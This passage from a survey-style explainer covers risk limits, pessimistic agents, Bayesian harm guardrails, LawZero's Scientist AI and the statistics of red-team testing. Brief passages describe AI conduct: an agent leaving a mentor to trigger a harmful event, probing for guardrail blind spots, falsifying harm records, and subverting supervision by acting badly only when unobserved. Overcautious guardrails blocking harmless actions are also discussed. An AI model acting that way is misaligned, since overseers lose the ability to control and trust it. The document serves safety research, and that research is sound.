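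Designers therefore often limit conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) instead. This is the average loss in the worst fraction ε of cases. For a loss L, it equals:

CVaR(L) = min { t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / ε }, over all numbers t

Suppose any loss above zero counts as harm. If the probability of harm were above ε, the worst fraction ε of cases would all be harmful, and their average loss, the CVaR, would be above zero. Keeping CVaR at or below zero therefore guarantees the chance constraint, which limits the probability of harm to ε. CVaR is also convex in the loss, which often means that an optimiser can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) uses CVaR for this reason in a method that trains a controller to copy an expert. The training adds a penalty only when the controller breaks the CVaR limit, which typically happens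 when conditions differ from those in the expert's demonstrations.

Unlike a chance constraint, CVaR depends on how bad the harm is. In the line example, let the loss be the load minus the capacity. The worst fifth of the measurements are −2 and −3, so CVaR is −2.5 and the line passes. If the closest measurement had been 50 megawatts over capacity, the ordinary chance constraint would still hold, since only one measurement in ten is unsafe and the limit is 0.2. But CVaR would be (50 − 3)/2 = 23.5, and the line would fail.

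This can make CVaR far stricter than the rule it replaces. If the grid agent's loss is −10 when all goes well and 10,000 in a catastrophe, CVaR at the 0.0005 level is zero or less only if the chance of catastrophe is below about 1 in 2 million, a thousand times lower than the original limit. Xie and Ahmed proved that the CVaR approximation can perform arbitrarily poorly, and rare, enormous losses are the kind of case where it does.

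### Learning agents with a limit on harm

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes how to make such an agent robust to errors in its estimates of where each action leads from each state. An imaginary opponent may replace each estimate with any probability distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of it, and the agent looks for the behaviour that does best against the most damaging replacements.

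Researchers have combined this idea with several kinds of safety limit. In *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Queeney and Benosman (2023) limited the expected number of unsafe steps. Their five simulated tasks involved swinging up a pole on a cart and making two-legged and four-legged robots walk or run. Each trial lasted 1,000 steps, and the limit was an expected 100 unsafe steps. During training, the method randomly altered the effects of the agent's actions and gave more weight to the most harmful alterations. Queeney and Benosman proved that this is equivalent to guarding against the worst distribution in a set.

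When tested in environments that differed from the training one, the robust agents stayed within the budget in 80 per cent of cases, compared with 51 per cent for standard safe reinforcement learning. They also earned 8 per cent more reward on average and had about half the safety cost. Agents trained against an adversary that sometimes took over their actions did about as well on safety, staying within the budget in 82 per cent of cases.

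However, a limit on an average is a weak safeguard against catastrophe. An agent could meet this budget by behaving perfectly in nine runs out of ten and unsafely throughout the tenth. *Distributionally Safe Reinforcement Learning under Model Uncertainty* (Chriat and Sun, 2023) also constrains an average. Its method replaces each proposed action with the closest one whose expected safety margin is acceptable under the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball. Chriat and Sun note that a chance constraint would fit the same framework.

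*Safe Wasserstein Constrained Deep Q-Learning* (Kandel and Moura, 2020) applies a robust chance constraint to an agent that learns to charge a lithium-ion battery quickly. The agent records the errors in its safety predictions and builds a Wasserstein ball around them. It then moves the safety boundary inwards far enough to cover the worst distribution of errors in the ball. As its predictions improve, the boundary moves back out. But the agent can measure only how its predictions change during learning, not how far they are from the truth, so Kandel and Moura acknowledge that the theoretical guarantee does not fully apply to real systems.

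*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to cap the worst-case probability of harm over a whole run, using a shield, a program that restricts the agent to actions it can show to be safe enough. In one test, the agent played a version of the video game Pacman, collecting coins while keeping the chance that a ghost ever caught it to 5 per cent or less. The shield treats the 5 per cent as an allowance for risk. Suppose the full 0.05 remains, and an action leads into a dangerous corridor with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2, and otherwise to complete safety. Pacman may take this action only if the worst-case chance of capture in the corridor is at most 0.25, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

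Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimated the shield's probability ranges from between 10 and 20,000 simulated samples of each action in each state, and compared their method with a shield that used a single best estimate of each probability. The single-estimate shield often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety limit when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields kept to the limit. With few samples, they earned less, and sometimes the ranges were so wide that no shield could meet the limit. The safety check used only 15 test runs for each of three random seeds. At a true capture rate of 5 per cent, those 45 runs would contain only about two captures, so the proof is better evidence for the guarantee than these counts are.

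In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) tested a similar limit on a simulated power grid with 14 connection points. The agent decides when to charge and discharge a battery, and the chance that the total overload on the lines exceeds a threshold must be at most 15 per cent. The method tracks how much more overload can accumulate before the total reaches the threshold, and it calculates the worst-case chance of exceeding the threshold among a set of models near the data. Lu and Yi measure relative entropy in the reverse of the usual direction, so the set can include outcomes absent from the data, which avoids the weakness Chen and colleagues identified.

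Lu and Yi compared their method with a standard one that limits the *expected* overload to 15 per cent of the threshold. By Markov's inequality, this also keeps the chance of exceeding the threshold to at most 15 per cent, but it excludes many behaviours that are safe enough. With 1,500 samples for each state and action, Lu and Yi's method found an acceptable policy in 59 of 60 trials, and with 5,000 it found the best permitted policy in all 60. The standard method found no policy that met its limit with up to 10,000 samples. With a million, its average return was only 0.2 per cent lower, so the main advantage of Lu and Yi's method was that it needed far less data.

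None of these experiments tests a limit close to 0.0005. The number of samples required for Lu and Yi's guarantee includes a term that grows with 1/ρ², where ρ is the gap between the limit and the violation probability of some safer policy. The gap can't be larger than the limit, so this term's minimum is 90,000 times larger at a limit of 0.0005 than at 0.15. If no policy passes the test, the algorithm returns "unresolved" instead of the least bad candidate. That would be a natural point for the grid agent to ask the engineer.

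### What a cap leaves out

A cap on the probability of catastrophe does not depend on how bad the catastrophe is. If a grid failure caused a loss of 10 million instead of 10,000, a limit of 0.0005 would still permit an action with a 0.0004 chance of causing it. The agent can include the size of the loss in the quantity it maximises, but then its designers have to assign a utility to catastrophe after all.

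If the quantity the agent maximizes leaves out catastrophe, the agent has no reason to prefer the safer of two options that are both within the limit. Suppose one version of the software change is worth 10 and has a 0.00049 chance of causing a catastrophe, while another is worth 9.9 and has a 0.000001 chance. The agent takes the first version to gain an extra 0.1. Once the loss of 10,000 from a catastrophe is included, the first version has an expected utility of 5.1 and the second has 9.89.

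The cap allows no trade-offs above the limit. In the earlier case where the only alternative to the change is a controlled blackout, both maxmin and the robust cap require the blackout when it is worth −90. If the blackout were worth −5,000, the maxmin agent would make the change, because the change's worst case is only −90.1. The capped agent would still choose the blackout, unless its designers had classed that as a catastrophe too. The exact limit therefore matters a great deal, and the method does not supply it. With the example's utilities and a known probability of catastrophe, acting stops being better than asking when that probability reaches about 0.0004, but calculating this threshold requires the utility of a catastrophe.

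A cap can also forbid every option. Suppose the old software has a 0.001 chance of failing catastrophically while the engineer considers the agent's question, and declining to act leaves it running. Acting, asking and declining then all exceed the cap, which does not rank them. Sunstein raises the same objection to strong precautionary principles. Designers need a fallback rule, such as choosing the option with the lowest worst-case probability of harm.

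Designers can instead cap how much an action adds to the probability of harm. In the earlier storm example, where an ordinary cap would forbid every action, this cap would ignore the storm's 5 per cent. But designers then have to choose a baseline to measure the increase from. If the baseline is leaving the dangerous old software in place, an agent could make a change that is nearly as dangerous and stay within the limit.

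### Many actions under one limit

Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. If an agent makes 1,000 independent changes, each with a 0.0005 chance of catastrophe, every change would pass the test on its own, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9995^1000, or about 39 per cent.

The usual reply is a joint chance constraint, which limits the probability that *any* of the actions causes harm:

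P(at least one catastrophe in n actions) ≤ ε for every P in C

The simplest way to satisfy a joint limit is to divide it among the actions. The chance of at least one catastrophe is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so this keeps the total within the limit however the failures are related. To keep the total for 1,000 changes to 0.0005, each change could have at most a 1 in 2 million chance of causing a catastrophe. Even under the grid agent's optimistic model, the chance is 1 in 10,000, so the agent would have to ask every time. With a joint limit of 5 per cent, the agent could make about 500 changes if its set contained only the optimistic model, but only five if the set included the pessimistic model.

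Dividing the limit can be much too strict if the failures tend to happen together. Suppose a single hidden flaw, which exists with probability 0.0005, would make all 1,000 changes fail. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then still 0.0005, so dividing the limit would make the agent a thousand times more cautious than necessary. The agent can't tell this from the individual probabilities, which are the same whether the failures are independent or share a cause, so it needs models of how the failures are related.

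*Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) points out that separate robust constraints can also be too strict, because the worst case for each may come from a different distribution. The northern line might be dangerous under one model and the southern line under another, although they are not both dangerous under any plausible model. A joint constraint applies each model to all the actions at once.

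But joint constraints are harder to compute, so researchers often avoid them. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies* uses only separate constraints. Kandel and Moura do the same for their battery, because the number of functions the agent has to learn would otherwise double with each constraint. Chen and colleagues solve the joint problem for Wasserstein balls when the uncertainty affects only the safety thresholds, such as the capacities of several lines, and not how strongly each decision affects the lines.

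The Pacman shield and Lu and Yi's battery controller apply a joint limit over time, since their budgets carry over from one step to the next, but each run starts with a new budget. At 5 per cent per game, Pacman is more likely than not to be caught at least once in 14 games. So designers have to decide what period the limit should cover and how to share it among copies of the agent. If the same software manages 1,000 independent grids and each copy may take a 0.0005 chance, the total chance is again 39 per cent. No copy could detect the problem from its own actions, so someone would have to divide the budget among them in advance.

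## Guarding against the worst model that the evidence still supports

Maxmin and the robust cap both guard against the worst model in a set, so one far-fetched model can determine what the agent does. The agent can use evidence to limit that influence by keeping a posterior over its world models, dropping those with too little weight, and guarding against the worst of the rest. Researchers have combined this idea with maxmin and with a cap on the probability of harm.

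### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe a reinforcement learner that ranks its world models by posterior weight. Starting with the most probable, it adds models to its set until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β. It then looks for the policy π, a rule for acting in every situation, with the best worst case:

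maximise min V(π, ν), over all world models ν in the set

V is the expected total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose the grid agent uses a β of 0.95. The optimistic model has a weight of only 0.90, so the agent adds the middle model to the set, which brings the total to 0.99. The worst-case value of acting across these two models is −0.01, so the agent asks the engineer. With a β below 0.90, the set would contain only the optimistic model, and the agent would make the change.

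Dropping the pessimistic model doesn't affect this choice, but it does change the choice in the earlier case, where the only alternative to acting is a controlled blackout worth −90. An agent that keeps all three models chooses the blackout. With a β of 0.95, the agent drops the pessimistic model and makes the change, because its worst case is then −0.01. If the pessimistic model is true, the change carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe.

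A pessimistic agent avoids anything unfamiliar, so it learns little on its own. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor, either a person or a policy that designers already know to be safe. When the agent defers, the mentor chooses the action rather than approving the agent's plan, because a person might not recognise that a plan leads to disaster, even if they would never carry out such a plan themselves.

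To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their posterior weights. It calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero. For example, if the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the mentor's value is 0.8, and the agent's worst-case value is 0.4, the agent defers with probability 0.2.

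### Events that have never happened before

The main safety theorem concerns events without precedent. Take any event E that a program could detect within certain limits on time and memory. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to make E happen for the first time, even if its designers never thought of E. The probability that the agent respects this precedent for its whole lifetime is at least

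1 − (1 − β)/w

where w is the prior weight of one particular world model. This model is a copy of the true one, except that all rewards are zero forever once E has happened.

Until E happens, the true model and its copy predict every observation equally well, so updating never changes the ratio of their weights. The true model's weight rarely collapses, for a reason explained below, so the copy's rarely does either. As long as the copy's weight is above 1 − β, all the other models together have a weight below β, so the agent has to include the copy in its set. An action that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses an action with a better worst case or, if there is none, defers.

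This guarantee may need a β very close to 1. With β at 0.95, the formula gives a probability above zero only if the copy's prior weight is more than 0.05. If that weight were one in a million, keeping the chance of a first occurrence below 1 per cent would take a β of at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first and using the resulting posterior as the new prior, which could greatly increase the true model's weight. However, the copy's weight remains a fixed fraction of the true model's, and under a prior that favours simple models, this fraction may be tiny if E is complicated to describe.

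The theorem also applies to welcome events, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing the first collapse of a grid may also refuse to attempt a new kind of repair. The protection ends once there is a precedent. If the mentor installs the new software once and rewards continue, this refutes the model that kept the agent from installing the software itself.

There is another gap when a catastrophe builds up gradually. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, but heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. Whatever the value of β, the agent eventually chooses heads noticeably more than half the time, so an observer watching the choices will become 99 per cent sure that the coin is biased. If reaching that level of certainty is the unprecedented event, the theorem implies that a very pessimistic agent will probably not make the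 choice that completes it, so the mentor must make that choice. The agent can therefore bring an event close and leave an unsuspecting mentor to trigger it.

### Why deferral fades

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and that the probability of deferring approaches zero. All the models in the agent's set come to predict correctly the consequences of what the agent and mentor actually do. The agent's worst-case estimate of the value of behaving like the mentor then approaches the true value, so it has little to gain by deferring. The models may still make different predictions about actions that nobody has tried, and the agent can go on avoiding those actions.

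These results describe what happens as learning continues forever, and they don't establish how long the agent will take to become competent. Cohen and Hutter explain that nobody can guarantee a bound on lost reward in every environment, because some contain traps from which no agent can recover. The proofs also require that the true environment be among the agent's models, which is doubtful for a world as complicated as ours. A set of models broad enough to make this plausible, such as everything a computer could simulate, makes the agent's calculations intractable.

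### Why the true model's weight rarely collapses

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use the posterior to put an upper bound on the probability of harm. They imagine a committee of experts whose theories fit the evidence equally well. One expert is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates can understate the danger if the right expert is in the minority. The highest estimate can't be lower than the right expert's, so it is a safe upper bound. If some theories are less plausible than others, the committee can drop the least plausible, as long as it doesn't drop the true one.

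Bad luck can make a true theory look implausible, but the chance of this is limited. Let w be the true model's current weight and p(z) the probability it gives to the next observation z. Let m(z) be the probability the agent gets for z by averaging all its models. After observing z, the agent changes the true model's weight to w·p(z)/m(z), so the inverse of the weight becomes m(z)/(w·p(z)). Since the true model generates the observation, the expected value of this inverse is:

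Σ p(z) · m(z)/(w·p(z)) = (1/w) Σ m(z) ≤ 1/w

The sum covers every observation possible under the true model, so the m(z) values add up to at most 1. The inverse of the true model's weight therefore never rises on average.

Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse of the true model's weight to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. The chance that the price ever reaches k times its starting level is at most 1/k, because otherwise an investor could expect to profit by buying now and selling at that level. So for any small δ, the chance that the true model's weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ, however long the agent keeps learning.

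If the grid agent's pessimistic model is true and starts with a weight of 0.01, the chance that its weight ever falls below 0.001 is at most 10 per cent. The actual chance is close to this limit, because the weight would fall that far if the first 235 runs on a test system were all clean, which has a 9.4 per cent chance of happening under the pessimistic model.

### The harm bound

To decide which models to keep, the agent lists them from most to least probable. It keeps a model if that model's weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of the model and all those above it:

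wₙ ≥ α(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

In the grid example, the fraction is 1 for the optimistic model, about 0.091 (0.09/0.99) for the middle one, and 0.01 for the pessimistic one. A *lower* α therefore makes the agent more cautious.

| α | Models in the set | Highest chance of catastrophe | Within a limit of 0.0005? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | optimistic | 0.0001 | yes |
| 0.05 | optimistic, middle | 0.001 | no |
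| 0.01 | all three | 0.01 | no |

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true model's prior weight, there is at least a 1 − δ chance that the highest estimate in the set is never below the true probability of harm, for any action at any step. This is because, with at least that chance, the true model's weight always stays above α. Since the combined weights never exceed 1, a weight above α is enough to keep the true model in the set.

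The condition on α is hard to meet. For 90 per cent confidence, α must be less than a tenth of the true model's prior weight. An α of 0.1 can never satisfy this, because no prior weight exceeds 1. An α of 0.05 satisfies it only if the true model's prior weight was more than 0.5. If the pessimistic model is true and had a prior weight of 0.01, α must be below 0.001. A realistic agent would have far more than three models, so the true one would probably have a tiny prior weight. The required α would then be so small that the set could include very far-fetched models.

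A simpler rule works if the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability of harm under that model, then uses the model with the largest product. After enough data, this model's probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability. For the grid agent, the products are 0.00009, 0.00009 and 0.0001, so it would use the pessimistic model's estimate of 0.01. But the proof doesn't establish how much data is enough. Observations also stop being independent draws when an agent changes its behaviour as it learns.

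A small α can also help against tampering. Suppose a sensor detects harm under one model, but only what someone has recorded as harm under another. While the records are accurate, the two models make the same predictions, so no amount of data can separate them. A sufficiently small α probably keeps both in the set. If falsifying the records counts as harm under the first model, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

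### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm has a known subset of ten features. A hidden list determines which features earn reward, and an arm's average reward is the number of those features it has. The actual reward varies around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible hidden lists as equally likely.

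The machine explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold, so the most profitable arms are the most dangerous. The threshold is roughly the average reward of the best arm in a typical game. A game lasts up to 25 steps and ends early if the machine explodes or the guardrail blocks every arm. The agent chooses at random among the arms the guardrail allows, favouring those with higher expected rewards.

Four guardrails each blocked any arm whose estimated chance of causing an explosion was above a limit. The experiment covered 10,000 games for various limits and values of α.

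| Source of the harm estimate | Explosions and rewards |
|---|---|
| The true hidden list, which a real guardrail would not know | Almost no explosions at low limits, but many at a limit of 0.1 |
| Posterior average | No explosions at low limits, but many at higher ones, usually with less reward than the guardrail that knew the truth |
| Worst model in the α set | Few explosions and little reward when α was near 0, many explosions when α was near 1 |
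| Model with the largest product of weight and harm | About as cautious as the α set with a low α |

With α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost every arm, even at the higher limits. Intermediate values of α gave results similar to those from the posterior average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions, and sometimes the reverse. So in this experiment, using the worst plausible model had no overall advantage over using the average.

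Even the guardrail that used the true model allowed many explosions at a limit of 0.1, because the limit applied to each step, not to the whole game. A 0.1 chance of an explosion at every step would give a 93 per cent chance of at least one over 25 steps.

A separate test measured how often the highest estimate in the α set was at least the true probability of harm. The agent chose arms at random in another 10,000 games, with no blocking or explosions. For larger values of α, the highest estimate met this standard far more often than the theory guaranteed. But the good overall score came from safer arms, and on arms with a true explosion probability of one half, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. A guardrail can therefore overestimate danger most of the time and still underestimate it for the actions that matter most.

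The experiment favours averaging because the simulation chose each hidden list with equal probability, as the agent assumed, so the posterior average was the correct probability given what the agent had seen. A worst-case rule is supposed to help when the prior is badly wrong, which the experiment did not test. It also did not test whether the theorem's choice of α is practical. With 1,024 equally likely lists, 90 per cent confidence requires an α below about 0.0001, at the end of the range where the guardrail blocks nearly everything.

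### What a working guardrail would still need

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem. Some simple theory may fit any amount of data and still imply that a harmless action is dangerous. A guardrail that keeps this theory will continue to block the action. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a mentor to demonstrate safe behaviour, as Cohen and Hutter do.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows that some excess caution may be unavoidable. For a language model that can produce any finite text, a computable guard can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide which outputs break the rules. If no algorithm can, any such guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The proof does not establish how often a guard would make mistakes in practice, so it is not an argument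 against guardrails that are usually right.

Computation is another obstacle. The bandit had only 1,024 hypotheses, but an agent in the real world would have to compute a posterior over an enormous number of theories and, before each action, find the most alarming plausible one. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to approximate both steps. They would also like bounds that need only partial theories, much as a person can imagine one way a plan might go wrong without modelling everything else.

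A neural network will make errors, and an agent that proposes many actions may learn to find those whose danger the network underestimates. Designers also have to translate an ordinary-language description of harm into an event that can be assigned a probability. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that this approach could become safer as computers improve, because more computation brings the estimates closer to the true posterior without requiring more data. But even an exact posterior can be misleading if there is little evidence about a rare catastrophe.

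### LawZero's disinterested predictor

An AI system that can estimate these risks might develop its own goals and understate a danger to achieve them. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, is trying to prevent this with a design called Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents LawZero's formal case for the design.

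The design's central component, the Predictor, receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Its training data separate facts from claims. If an engineer reports that a valve is safe, the data include as fact only that the engineer said so, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the valve is safe. This should teach it to explain what people write instead of imitating them.

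Because the Predictor learns only from a fixed set of past data, training also never rewards it for the effects of its answers. The paper calls this property consequence-invariance. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger of such rewards with the example of a footballer who forecasts a defeat and then loses on purpose to make the forecast accurate.

Separate code uses the Predictor as a guardrail on its own answers. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would and a 30 per cent chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. More precisely, the guardrail compares the log-odds of harm with and without the answer, where the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). A rise from 0.0001 to 0.00028 therefore counts the same as a rise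 from 0.1 to 0.24, although the second raises the probability of harm far more.

This guardrail's Predictor approximates the posterior average, which is 0.00028 for the grid agent, rather than looking for the worst model that the evidence still supports. The designers choose a cautious threshold to allow for errors. The design therefore has much the same strengths and weaknesses as averaging when models disagree about a catastrophe.

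### What the safety theorem covers

Bengio and colleagues' 2026 theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. They group all possible Predictors into bands according to how well they fit the training objective. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. Let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction within a band. Then at every stage of training:

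P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the strength of the result depends on whether C and R are small. Nobody can calculate either directly. The paper argues that C should be small because consequence-invariant training doesn't reward being dangerous, and that R should be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors.

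In one illustration, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail has to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error and the errors are independent, the fraction making all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000). The theorem doesn't require independence, but this figure does, and a learned system's errors may share a cause, like the hidden flaw that would make all 1,000 grid changes fail together. A Predictor with one false belief about emotional dependence could misjudge thousands of messages at once. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous Predictors within narrow bands. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

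The theorem doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. It also measures danger by the posterior rather than by what is true, so it doesn't address whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. These omissions are serious for the grid agent because one honest underestimate is enough to cause its catastrophe. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, likewise leaves out one-off honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and the safety of larger agents built on the Predictor.

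The analysis assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice. If the old grid software might fail while everyone waits, the designers need a separate analysis. They also have to show that the risks of many individually acceptable answers won't add up to an unacceptable total. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers but leave the details to future work.

The paper sets requirements for separating facts from claims but gives no finished algorithm and reports no experiments with a trained Predictor. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes LawZero's immediate goal as a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core components at scale. In November, Be Giant still described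 the system as under development.

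## Which models belong in the set, and how far data can settle it

Under every cautious rule, the agent's decision depends on which models are in the set it guards against. With a limit of 0.0005 on the chance of catastrophe, the grid agent makes the change if its set contains only the optimistic model, but asks the engineer if the set also includes the middle model. An agent whose set is too narrow may treat a dangerous action as safe, while too wide a set rules out nearly everything useful. Bradley (2024), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, observes that most theories of ambiguity take the set as given. They don't settle whether its size should reflect the evidence or the decision-maker's dislike of ambiguity.

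### What a clean record can establish

The most direct way to shrink the set is to run trials and discard the models under which the results would be very unlikely. If each trial has an independent chance p of catastrophe, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95 per cent upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. Statisticians call the result the rule of three, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits its formal treatment to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

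| Chance of catastrophe to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 (pessimistic model) | 299 |
| 0.001 (middle model) | 2,995 |
| 0.0005 (the limit) | 5,990 |
| 0.0001 (optimistic model) | 29,956 |

After 100 clean trials, the probability of catastrophe could still be as high as about 3 per cent, three times the pessimistic model's figure. Showing that it is within the limit takes about 6,000 clean trials. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) use a stricter version of this test in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, splitting the 5 per cent allowance for error between an upper and a lower bound, which would require about 7,400.

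The 95 per cent describes how reliable the test is, not how likely the grid is to be safe. If engineers tested 100 systems that each had a 0.0005 chance of catastrophe per trial, about five would pass. How far to trust a pass therefore depends on the prior, meaning how common such systems were before testing.

Kaur measures how strongly a clean record favours one rate of harm over a rate twice as high. On a benchmark of 520 harmful requests to a language model, a clean result favours a rate of 0.5 per cent over 1 per cent by a factor of nearly 14, but it favours 0.05 per cent over 0.1 per cent by a factor of only 1.3. When the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean results can't shift the odds by a factor of two. Kaur concludes that at such low rates developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for another kind of evidence.

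A stress test could provide more evidence than an ordinary trial if it made a dangerous system fail 90 per cent of the time and a safe one 10 per cent of the time. A safe system would then be nine times as likely to pass as a dangerous one, so Kaur calculates that a single pass is worth about 4,400 ordinary trials at a harm rate of 0.1 per cent. But to design such a test for the grid, engineers would need a good idea of how the new software might fail.

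### When conditions change

The rule of three assumes that the trials come from the same conditions as deployment. Suppose the new grid software fails a tenth of the time during heat waves, which make up 1 per cent of its operating time, and never fails otherwise. Its overall chance of catastrophe is 0.001, twice the limit. If engineers run all 6,000 trials in mild weather, they will see no failures.

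For language models, the change can be as small as a rewording. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, took 309 harmful requests and had another model paraphrase each one 25 times without trying to defeat any safeguards. One request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated 1 in a million chance of getting a harmful answer from Phi-4, but its worst paraphrase had a 19 per cent chance. Someone who made the original request 6,000 times would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers.

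How tightly test results can bound the risk also depends on whether an agent keeps its progress after a failure. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an AI agent that must pass four milestones to complete a dangerous task. Evaluators start it ten times just before each milestone, and it fails every time. If each failure in deployment sends the agent back to the beginning, these results show with 97.5 per cent confidence that it has at most a 1 per cent chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, they support the same bound for only 10 attempts.

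Both figures depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in deployment is never higher than in the test, whatever has happened before. Their evaluation doesn't test this assumption. Suppose a hidden condition is present in a tenth of deployments, and the agent passes every milestone when it is present and none when it is absent. Tested separately, each milestone has a 10 per cent success rate. Multiplying the rates gives a 1 per cent chance of passing two in a row, but the real chance is 10 per cent.

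An AI system might also change its own behaviour between test and deployment. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that a system trying to subvert supervision might cause harm only in the rare cases where supervision will fail. More trials under supervision would not reveal this.

### Estimating rare behaviour without waiting for it

AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* lists as a research priority the problem of estimating probabilities too small to measure by random sampling, which Wu and Hilton posed in 2025. Angell and colleagues approach it with importance sampling. They alter a language model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the alteration:

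estimate = (1/k) Σ h(x) · p(x)/q(x)

Here k is the number of sampled answers, h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if not, and p and q are the answer's probabilities under the original and altered models. A harmful answer that is 100 times more likely under the altered model counts as a hundredth of a harmful answer. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match ordinary sampling.

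Such estimates reveal danger that a single test misses. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6 per cent of the answers were harmful. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

Other methods need less access to the model or can estimate smaller probabilities. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sampled only from the original model but put more of their sampling effort into partial answers that seemed to be heading towards harm. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated the chance of extreme resource use in 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, from as few as 200 evaluations. However, their estimates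 apply to prompts drawn from a distribution they constructed, not to what users ask.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in small models. Their method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, if an event requires six stages, and each has a one-in-ten chance given the stage before, the event has a one-in-a-million chance. The method usually beat an older one when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, the older method could win because it tended to overestimate. An agent guarding against catastrophe has reason to prefer overestimates.

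Nazeri and colleagues search the tree of a model's possible answers to one prompt and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones they find. If they can reliably recognise harmful answers, the total is a certain, not statistical, lower bound on the chance of a harmful answer. Such a bound can show that a model is unsafe but can't certify that it is safe. In one run, they asked a small Llama model for the best ways to rob a bank. The search proved that the chance of a harmful answer was at least 1.3 in a million. Sampling of the same length found no harmful answer and gave an upper bound of 10 per cent, about 75,000 times higher.

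Changed conditions are also a problem when forecasting from test queries to future ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from the riskiest test queries to a much larger number of deployment queries, assuming that future queries will resemble past ones. Angell and colleagues accurately predicted the worst-case risk for held-out paraphrases, but they had split a single collection at random, which guarantees that the held-out paraphrases resemble the rest.

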